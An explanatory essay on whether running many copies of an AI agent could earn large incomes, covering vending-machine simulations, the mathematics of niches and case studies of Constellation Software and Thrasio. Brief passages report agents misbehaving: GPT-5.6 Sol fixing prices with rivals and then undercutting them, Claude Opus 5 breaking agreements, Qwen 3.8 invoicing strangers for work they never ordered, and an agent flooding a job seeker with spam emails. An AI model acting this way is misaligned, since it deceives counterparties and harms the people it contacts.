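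A simulation from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents on running businesses, can show some of this competition. Each agent gets $500 and a vending machine, and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives final balances for three models working alone and then running machines at the same location.

| Model | Alone | Sharing a location |
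|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

Sharing a location cut the combined balance by 22 percent. Three machines in one place still made well over twice the average for a single machine, so one machine alone would not have used up the demand there. The test used three different models instead of copies of one, and it included only four shared games, so it is at best a rough guide to how copies would perform.

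Andon Labs found that these three models didn't collude. In an earlier contest, described in *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to agree on a minimum price, then immediately undercut them, while Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements. The contest scored each agent separately, which rewards cheating. Copies told to maximise one owner's total income would have much less reason to cheat.

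### Copies tend to have the same ideas

An owner could avoid the price limit by having each copy sell something different. This works only to the extent that buyers see the products as different, and copies of one model often come up with similar products.

In 2024, Si, Yang and Hashimoto had a Claude model generate 4,000 research ideas on a topic and found that only about 200 were distinct. The same year, Doshi and Hauser gave some short-story writers ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated these writers' stories as more creative than those written without AI help, but the stories also resembled one another more. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that models from different companies give very similar answers to open-ended questions, so an agent's work may also resemble that of rivals running on another model.

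Agents looking for business ideas also seem to choose similar ones. In the three-day trial by Bottleneck Labs, Qwen 3.8 offered to audit people's code, GPT-5.6 Sol offered to fix their landing pages, and Grok 4.5 offered to rewrite their résumés. In a simulated test described in Inverted Passion's *Asking agents to make money to survive*, an agent emailed website owners to offer a $75 audit. All four offered to check or repair something the customer already had, and all four looked for customers by writing to strangers. Four cases don't prove much, but they come from several different models.

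To see what overlap does to income, let an owner sell n products, each with its own version of the spreadsheet demand. The price of each product depends partly on sales of the others:

price = 100 − (own sales + g × sales of the others)/1,000

Here g measures the overlap. At g = 0 the products have entirely separate buyers, and at g = 1 they are interchangeable. If the owner sells the same amount of each, the most profitable amount is 45,000/(1 + g(n − 1)) of each product, always at a price of $55. The highest combined profit is then

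$2.025 million × n/(1 + g(n − 1))

| Overlap between products (g) | Profit from 10 products | Profit from 100 products |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20.25 million | $202.5 million |
| 0.1 | $10.66 million | $18.58 million |
| 0.5 | $3.68 million | $4.01 million |
| 0.9 | $2.23 million | $2.25 million |
| 1 | $2.03 million | $2.03 million |

With an overlap of only 0.1, going from 10 products to 100 raises profit by about three quarters instead of tenfold. However many products the owner adds, profit can't exceed $2.025 million divided by the overlap, g. At an overlap of 0.5, that limit is $4.05 million, and 100 products earn nearly all of it.

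The owner can reduce the overlap by sending each copy to a different industry or giving it different private data. A good owner would probably do this, so similarity between copies limits income less than the number of buyers does. But similarity would still affect an agent that copied itself and gave every copy the same instructions.

### Many copies behind one reputation

Clients who can't judge an agent's skill often rely on its record. Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, studied this in a simulated freelance market. In each round, an agent either bids for jobs or spends its time training. The market then ranks the bids by a score that, leaving out a random element, is proportional to

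reputation^0.6 × price^(−0.4)

Reputation runs from 0 to 1, and each agent has a separate one for each type of job. By this formula, an agent with a reputation of 0.5 would have to charge about 59 percent less to match one with a reputation of 0.9. A new copy with its own account could therefore win work only at a large discount, even if it is as skilled as the copy with the better record.

AI agents can also take many jobs at once. The researchers found that raising this capacity let the agents with the best reputations win a disproportionate share of the work. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone gets the same amount and approaches 1 when one agent gets everything. The coefficient was 0.70 in a market with one type of job. With 64 types it was 0.24, because agents could build reputations in different specialities.

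These concentration figures come from 100 agents that acted at random, so they reflect the rules of the market more than the decisions of language models. The simulation also leaves out compute costs, disputes and collusion. Still, the mechanism is plausible, so an owner may earn more by putting many copies behind one well-reviewed account than by giving each copy its own.

That account's income would grow quickly while there were jobs left to win from rivals. After that, the owner would have to cut prices or find another speciality. The number of jobs in the simulation didn't depend on how many agents wanted them, so a winning agent took work from the others.

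Copies that share a reputation also share the damage when one of them makes a mistake. If each copy has a 1 percent chance a year of making a mistake bad enough to ruin the shared account, an owner with 45 copies has a 36 percent chance of losing the account each year.

Prices varied a lot among the language models in a separate experiment. GPT-OSS-120B won jobs at an average of 55 percent of the client's budget and took 15 percent of the market. GPT-5 charged 74 percent and earned nearly as much from fewer winning bids. When Chiu and colleagues showed agents the winning prices from the previous round, winning bids in the late rounds averaged 61 percent of the budget, compared with 71 percent when prices stayed secret. If an owner's copies bid against one another and can see the winning prices, they could push down the owner's prices in the same way.

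### What agents have earned so far

The newest test with real money, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, began on 30 November 2026. Three models each started five online businesses. Every business had $1,000, a bank account, a website and 77 hours to make a profit. Faisal's *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026) reports that the rules banned unsolicited messages and required a product that customers couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

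| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

All 15 businesses lost money, a total of $2,742 excluding the cost of running the models. GPT-6.2 Astra came first by spending very little. It had calculated that doing nothing would be most profitable, and 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) attributes that conclusion more to pessimism than to data.

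Running more copies of Claude Fable 5.2's five businesses would have multiplied the losses, because the businesses found buyers but didn't cover their costs. Together they spent about $1,711 to make 11 sales, or $156 per sale, while the average sale brought in only $63. A shop selling same-day funeral programmes took in $338 from two sales, the most of any Fable business, yet its $503 loss was the largest of all 15 businesses.

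The gap is smaller than it looks, though. All 12 sales came through Google Ads, and only 1.7 percent of the people who clicked on Fable's ads bought anything, compared with about 4 percent for a typical business run by people. If Fable had matched that rate with the same spending, it would have made about 26 sales at $66 each and come close to breaking even before compute costs. A 77-hour trial is also too short for a business to win repeat customers or learn much from its ads.

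Sending more messages hasn't worked better than buying ads. The seven agents that Bottleneck Labs tested sent 2,797 emails and attracted 11 genuine visitors and no customers. Qwen 3.8 ran into limits on its email accounts, so it sent 50 strangers invoices for work they hadn't ordered. One job seeker complained publicly about getting around three emails a day from Grok's résumé service. If a thousand copies emailed the same people, email providers would probably block them sooner, and fewer people would read the emails that got through.

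Andon Labs has also put agents in charge of physical shops, where people do the manual work. A Stockholm café run by a Gemini agent opened in mid-April 2026. By mid-May it had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 on setup and purchases such as 3,000 rubber gloves (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). Six months later, most days still brought fewer than ten purchases (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*). On many days, the agent's compute cost at least as much as the café took in. The company's San Francisco store was also losing money quickly in September (Slashdot, 2026, *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store*).

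Vending machines have done better than the online shops. Anthropic's first report on the machine in its San Francisco office (2025) described Claude losing money on it. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026) that within six months the machine was doing so well it had become "a bit boring", and that people probably couldn't do much better. His company installed the machine, so he is not an independent judge. Customers also walk past an office machine every day, an advantage the online shops lacked.

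Buying a business that already has customers gives an agent a similar advantage. Skyfall AI bought three businesses and put an agent called Steve-001 in charge of them. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* that monthly revenue at one has since grown by 127.7 percent, while revenue at another is still 3 percent below its level at purchase. An owner could repeat this without finding new customers from nothing, but would have to pay for each business, so revenue growth alone doesn't show whether a purchase was worth its price.

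In simulations, agents can already make far more than they cost to run. GPT-6 Astra leads the September 2026 rankings in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, where it turned $500 into an average of $15,515 over a simulated year. A run typically produces 60 to 100 million tokens of output, which would cost $600 to $1,000 at an illustrative $10 per million tokens, plus the cost of input. The best scores have been rising by about $822 a month as agents get better at running one machine, but that machine's customers will buy only a limited number of snacks.

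### Where extra copies do multiply income

Vending machines in separate buildings are an example of a business that can grow by copying. By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven across the offices of different companies, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). A machine in one office doesn't take customers from a machine across town, so g in the overlap formula is zero, and a second machine in an equally good office should double the profit.

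An owner can test whether another copy adds income by placing one in a new location and checking whether sales at the existing locations fall. The test is harder online because one website can already serve the whole world. Two copies that sell the same service through different websites often compete for the same searches and ad space, even if the sites look nothing alike.

Extra copies also help when the existing ones can't keep up with orders, which is more likely in a market as deep as the one for North Korea's remote programmers. The owner would then see a growing backlog or be turning away clients at the current price. The owner would also need to compare that price with the compute cost, because a copy that costs $25 a job to run loses money on jobs that pay $20.

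The agents in recent trials were far from that point. One that Bottleneck Labs tested slept for more than 40 hours straight, and an identical second agent would have had nothing to do either.

The best reason to run many copies may be to search for new niches. Even if each niche can support only a few copies, a thousand copies could try a thousand ideas at once and keep the ones that make money. Publishers do something similar when they release many books in the hope of a hit.

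We don't yet know how often such a search would succeed. None of the 15 businesses in the latest trial made a profit, but if 18 percent of attempts succeeded, 15 straight failures would still happen about one time in twenty. The true rate could therefore be zero or high enough to make searching very worthwhile. Longer trials, with each model starting hundreds of businesses, would give a more precise estimate.

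The copies could waste much of their effort on similar ideas. The 15 businesses lost an average of $183 each. At that rate, 4,000 attempts would cost about $731,000. If one idea in a hundred works and all the ideas are different, the owner finds 40 profitable niches for about $18,300 each. If only 200 of the ideas are distinct, as in the experiment by Si, Yang and Hashimoto, the owner finds two, at about $366,000 each. The owner would spend much less if one copy collected all the ideas and removed the duplicates before the others spent money on them.

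## How many separate niches would it take to earn a billion dollars a year?

An owner whose agent copies keep finding profitable niches can add up the income from all of them. If every niche yields the same profit, the number required is

niches needed = target / (niche spending × accessible share × profit margin)

In a niche where buyers spend $10 million a year, a seller that wins 20 percent of that spending and keeps half of it as profit makes $1 million, so it needs 1,000 such niches to make $1 billion. If rivals hold its share to 5 percent, it needs 4,000. Eliminating every cost would raise the margin from 50 to 100 percent, which would only halve the number of niches needed.

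The table shows how many niches it would take to earn $1 billion a year. Two of its examples belong to Constellation Software, a Toronto company that has spent three decades buying small software makers.

| Profit per niche | Niches needed | A seller of about this size |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 10,000 | A subscription app that takes in $10,000 a month |
| $1 million | 1,000 | An average Constellation business |
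| $10 million | 100 | A freelance seller with a third of an average Upwork subcategory |
| $100 million | 10 | Altera, Constellation's hospital software business |

The app and freelance figures leave out some costs, so the actual number of niches needed would be higher. An investor in the *Q2 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) calculated that Altera has generated about $400 million of cash in four years. But its annual revenue has dropped from a little over $800 million to $646 million, so even a niche of this size may need replacing. A market as large as the one for AI models would be enough on its own.

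### When the best niches are much better than the rest

Real niches differ enormously in size, and a sensible owner enters the best ones first. Suppose the best niche yields $50 million a year, the second yields half of that, the third a third, and the k-th yields 50/k million. The total from n niches is then roughly

50 × (ln n + 0.577) million dollars

The first ten niches bring in $146 million a year. After that, each tenfold increase in the number of niches adds only about $115 million. Reaching a billion takes about 270 million niches, and the last one yields 18 cents a year.

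Now let the k-th niche yield 50/√k million instead. The total is roughly

50 × (2√n − 1.46) million dollars

and it reaches a billion at only 115 niches. Yet the two cases look fairly similar at first. The second niche yields $25 million in one and $35 million in the other.

Both are examples of a more general rule in which the k-th niche yields 50/k^a million. The exponent a measures how quickly niches shrink.

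| Exponent a | Profit of the tenth niche | Niches needed for $1 billion | Profit of the last niche |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50 million | 20 | $50 million |
| 0.5 | $15.8 million | 115 | $4.7 million |
| 0.8 | $7.9 million | About 2,800 | About $88,000 |
| 1 | $5 million | About 270 million | 18 cents |
| 1.2 | $3.2 million | Out of reach | – |

When a is above one, the total levels off no matter how many niches the owner adds. For a = 1.2, it levels off at about $280 million. To earn a billion dollars a year, the owner would need to find a bigger best niche, because adding small ones can't raise the total enough.

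Nobody seems to have measured this exponent for the niches an AI agent could enter, but app revenue figures give a rough idea. The top one percent of app publishers took 91 percent of app revenue in early 2022. If between 100,000 and a million publishers were earning money, an exponent of 1.2 to 1.3 would produce that share. These figures cover sellers rather than niches, though, and some of the inequality comes from good and bad apps competing for the same buyers.

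Constellation's businesses look less unequal in revenue. If Altera is the largest of its roughly 1,600 businesses, an exponent of about 0.8 fits both Altera's revenue and the company's total, but many other curves would fit those two numbers equally well. Constellation also chooses which businesses to buy, so it probably avoids the tiniest markets. It sells to organisations that need specialised software to operate, which may depend less on hits than selling apps to the public does.

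These calculations all assume that the owner finds the largest niches first. An owner who finds them in random order would need more.

### Small niches have to pay for themselves

At the five to six dollars an hour that Bottleneck Labs paid, running one copy of an agent around the clock costs about $50,000 a year. If each niche needs its own full-time copy, any niche that brings in less than that loses money.

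With an exponent of 1, the cost rules out every niche beyond the thousandth and limits the owner's profit to about $324 million a year. With an exponent of 0.8, profit peaks at about $903 million, just short of the target. With an exponent of 0.5, the cost hardly matters, because it raises the number of niches needed only from 115 to 116. Cheaper compute is therefore most valuable to an owner whose niches are mostly small. Having one copy look after several niches can also help, and seems likely to work for a simple app that needs attention once a week.

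Most attempts to enter a niche will probably fail. If 3 percent succeed, 100 successes take about 3,300 attempts on average. An owner who made only 3,300 attempts would have close to an even chance of getting fewer than 100 successes. Being 95 percent sure of at least 100 would take about 3,900 attempts.

The success rate also sets a minimum size for niches worth looking for. If each attempt costs $2,000, each success costs about $67,000, including the failures. A niche that yields $10,000 a year would take nearly seven years to earn that back, and by then a better model may have made the product unnecessary.

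A seller could earn the whole billion from 10,000 subscription apps that each made $10,000 a month. At the 4.6 percent success rate that RevenueCat found, getting that many would take about 217,000 launches, more than everybody in the world now makes in a year. The success rate would surely drop if one seller tried this.

Profitable niches don't last forever either. An owner who has 100 and loses a tenth of them each year needs ten replacements a year to stay at 100, and finding them takes about another 330 attempts annually.

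### Customers who turn up in several niches

A restaurant might buy booking software, a menu designer and a payroll service, which look like three separate niches. If it pays for all three from one software budget, a seller in all of them will take some sales from itself.

The overlap formula for agent copies also applies to niches. If each niche would yield $10 million a year on its own, 100 niches with no overlap earn $1 billion a year. With an overlap of 0.005, it takes 199 niches. With an overlap of 0.01, the total approaches $1 billion as niches are added but never reaches it.

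In practice, overlap between niches is uneven. Wineries and taxi firms share almost no spending, while two services for restaurants may share a lot, so an owner can avoid much of the problem by spreading across unrelated industries. Shared customers can also be useful, because a customer who already trusts the seller costs less to win than a new one. Constellation owns software for hospitals, doctors' offices, pharmacies and care homes, and the head of one of its healthcare groups says the businesses sell each other's products.

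### A thousand niches can share the same risk

A seller in many niches can lose one without much harm, but how well protected it is overall depends on the correlation r between niches, which is 0 when their incomes vary independently and 1 when they rise and fall together.

If every niche has the same average income and the same variance, σ², and every pair has correlation r, the variance of the average income across N niches is

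σ² × (1 + (N − 1)r) / N

For M independent niches, it would be σ²/M. Setting the two equal shows that N correlated niches spread risk only as well as

M = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent ones.

| Niches | Independent equivalent, r = 0.01 | Independent equivalent, r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 10.0 |

At a correlation of 0.1, going from 100 niches to 10,000 makes the seller's income barely any safer. M can never exceed 1/r.

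Suppose a seller expects $1 million a year from each of 1,000 niches, and income from each niche typically differs from that by half. If the niches are independent, total income typically differs from $1 billion by only $16 million. If the correlation between niches is 0.1, it typically differs by about $159 million. Most businesses could survive a shortfall of that size, but one with large fixed debts might not.

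Even when the average correlation between niches is low, a thousand of them can also lose their income at once if they all depend on one platform, bank or cloud provider and it closes the owner's account. An AI agent would probably have several of these shared weak points, including the model itself. If a government banned the model or somebody found a reliable way to trick it, all of the agent's businesses would have the same problem at the same time.

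### Constellation Software, one small market at a time

Constellation Software is probably the best real example of a billion-dollar income built from small niches. It buys companies that each make software for one market. Its *Annual Information Form* (2025) lists more than 150 of these markets, including notaries, wineries, marinas, taxi dispatchers and cabinet makers. No customer accounted for more than 2 percent of revenue in 2024.

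Constellation Software had over 1,600 companies and 69,000 employees in early 2026, according to Morningstar's *Constellation Software Inc*. In its 2025 results, Constellation Software (2026) reported $11.6 billion in revenue and about $1.68 billion in free cash flow available to shareholders, which is the cash left after running costs, interest, tax and outside owners' share. Divided among 1,600 companies, that is an average of about $7.3 million in revenue, $1.05 million in free cash flow and 43 employees each. At that average, earning a billion dollars a year in free cash flow would take about 950 companies.

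It would take many more businesses if the cost of buying them counted. Net income, which deducts a yearly charge for past acquisitions, was only $512 million, or $320,000 per business. At that rate, earning a billion would take about 3,100 businesses. But 2025 was a poor year for net income, partly because of large one-off charges, so the true number is probably between that and the earlier estimate.

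The number of niches also depends on how narrowly each one is defined. Software for Dutch notaries doesn't compete with software for French ones, so a single market on Constellation's list may contain several niches. Its billion could have come from as few as about 90 niches, if each type of customer counts as one, or as many as 950, if each separate business does.

The businesses Constellation buys grow slowly once it owns them. Revenue rose by 15 percent in 2025, but organic growth, which excludes acquisitions, was only 4 percent. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue rose by 19 percent to $3.51 billion, with organic growth of 2 percent, according to Morningstar's *Constellation Software Reports Higher 3Q Profit Boosted by Acquisitions* (2026). Most of these niches seem to be close to the limit of what one seller can earn from them, so the company grows by entering more.

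Growing this way gets harder with size. When a group owns 100 equal businesses, buying one more makes it 1 percent bigger. When it owns 1,600, one more adds 0.06 percent. If Constellation's existing businesses grow by 4 percent a year, it has to add the equivalent of about 180 average businesses every year to grow by 15 percent. *Constellation Software 2026 AGM Update*, on a shareholders' blog (thepursuitofcompounding, 2026), estimates that the company must invest $1.5 billion to $1.8 billion a year to keep up its past growth, and that 200 small purchases a year no longer make enough difference. Constellation now also makes larger purchases and buys stakes in listed companies such as Asseco and Sabre.

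Larger purchases are harder to manage. Mark Miller, Constellation's president, told analysts in August that one person can easily understand what a business of $4 million or $5 million needs, but a much larger one takes a team. Constellation tries to break up the large companies it buys into smaller units.

Each unit of Constellation Software has its own manager and accounts, and a small head office mostly decides where to invest. In *Selected Investor Questions Received Through October 4, 2018* (2018), management said it tries to monitor the units lightly because autonomy motivates people and bureaucracy demotivates them. Even so, the company paid its administrative staff $1.18 billion in 2025, about $740,000 per business.

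Improving a business takes years. Constellation's chief financial officer, Jamal Baksh, says the companies it bought before 2025 have profit margins in the high 20s or 30s percent. Those it bought in 2025 started at around 16 or 17 percent and have reached 20. Constellation was founded in 1995 and has taken about three decades to build its present income.

Constellation's customers have so little in common that trouble in one market rarely affects another. When one South American business lost a large customer, the whole group's growth fell by only about 0.3 percentage points. But all 1,600 of its businesses sell software, so cheap AI coding could affect them all at once. Investors may be wrong about the danger, but their fear of it helped halve Constellation's share price from its peak, even though Miller said in May that the company had seen no customers leave because of AI.

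### Thrasio and the trouble with two hundred Amazon brands

Thrasio, a Massachusetts company started in 2018, tried something similar much faster. It bought small brands that sold through Amazon, such as Angry Orange, which makes pet odour remover. It planned to run them more efficiently than their founders could by sharing teams for advertising, supply and product listings.

Thrasio raised more than $3 billion in equity and debt and bought over 200 brands. It said it made about $100 million in profit on $500 million of sales in 2020, when it owned around 100 brands. That is roughly $1 million in profit per brand, close to Constellation's cash per business, so the two companies had found niches of about the same size.

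In February 2024, Thrasio filed for bankruptcy protection. It came out that June, after lenders agreed to cut its debt by about $495 million.

Thrasio bought many brands during the pandemic, when online sales were unusually high and rival buyers were bidding up the price of brands. Online shopping then slowed, shipping and advertising became more expensive, and the company had too much unsold stock. Pet products and mattress covers have different customers, but nearly all of Thrasio's brands relied on Amazon and had benefited from the same boom, so owning two hundred of them gave it much less protection than one might expect.

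The brands were also easier for customers to replace than Constellation's software. Someone buying odour remover can choose a different brand every time, but a marina that runs its bookings on one program will be reluctant to switch. About three quarters of Constellation's revenue comes from maintenance and other recurring fees.

Thrasio raised about $15 million for each brand it bought, although some of that money paid for stock and running costs. A brand making $1 million of profit a year would take 15 years to earn that back, before interest. Buying a niche avoids most of the failed attempts, but a buyer who overpays can lose more on one acquisition than on hundreds of failed websites.

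### Which of these costs could an AI lower?

Constellation spends about half of its revenue on staff, so in principle AI could save it a lot of money. The totals below come from Constellation Software's *Management’s Discussion and Analysis* (2026), and the averages again assume 1,600 businesses.

| Staff cost in 2025 | Total | Per business |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | $1,615 million | $1.01 million |
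| Maintenance | $1,223 million | $0.76 million |
| Professional services | $1,202 million | $0.75 million |
| General and administrative | $1,181 million | $0.74 million |
| Sales and marketing | $702 million | $0.44 million |

If AI halved research and development costs and nothing else changed, each business would keep another $500,000 a year before tax, and earning a billion dollars a year would take about 640 businesses instead of 950. Halving the whole staff bill would cut the number to about 345. An owner with very capable agents might manage without most of the staff, but would still need hundreds of niches of this size.

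Constellation probably couldn't keep all of these savings, because rivals would have the same tools and some customers might build their own software. Customers also pay for someone to answer the phone when a system fails, and they may not accept an anonymous agent in that role.

David Nyland, who runs the Constellation subsidiary Lumine, says the time from an idea to finished software has fallen from months to hours. But Miller told analysts in August that the company had seen no real increase in organic growth from AI, because a product that is quick to build still has to be sold to customers who have a budget and a problem worth paying to solve.

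An AI's largest advantage may be in management. Miller says the main constraint on organising Constellation's businesses by market is finding the right leader for each market, and that such people take a long time to develop. An owner of AI agents could copy a good manager as soon as it had one. Baksh reviews growth trends at about 900 of the businesses and follows up on anything odd, whereas an agent could read every unit's accounts every day. Copies working for one owner also wouldn't need the bonuses that Constellation pays its managers. Knowledge of customers is harder to copy, because a manager who understands wineries won't necessarily be useful to a notary.

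Thrasio's problems would have been harder to automate away. An AI could have written its product listings, tested its ads and perhaps predicted demand more accurately, but it would still have had to pay for stock, shipping and interest, and to depend on Amazon. An agent that sells only digital products has an advantage over Thrasio because it doesn't have to pay for stock or shipping.

Buying companies might be the part of the work that AI speeds up least. Founders often sell only once in their lives, and Constellation spends years getting to know them. Constellation also has plenty of competition. One newer rival, Beacon, buys software companies that serve customers such as campgrounds and soccer leagues, then rebuilds their products with AI. *Beacon is building an AI empire by fixing Main Street’s software* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that Beacon has raised $560 million and bought 45 companies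 since 2024. It also reports that Beacon adds staff to the companies it buys, so for now its method still relies on people.

By June, Beacon was buying about one company a week (Dina, 2026, *Beacon raises $225M for its 'anti-PE' AI roll-up*). At that pace, buying 1,000 companies would take about 19 years. Beacon has raised about $12 million per company so far, so 1,000 companies would require about $12 billion. An agent that already had $12 billion could earn a billion dollars a year from an ordinary investment returning a little over 8 percent.
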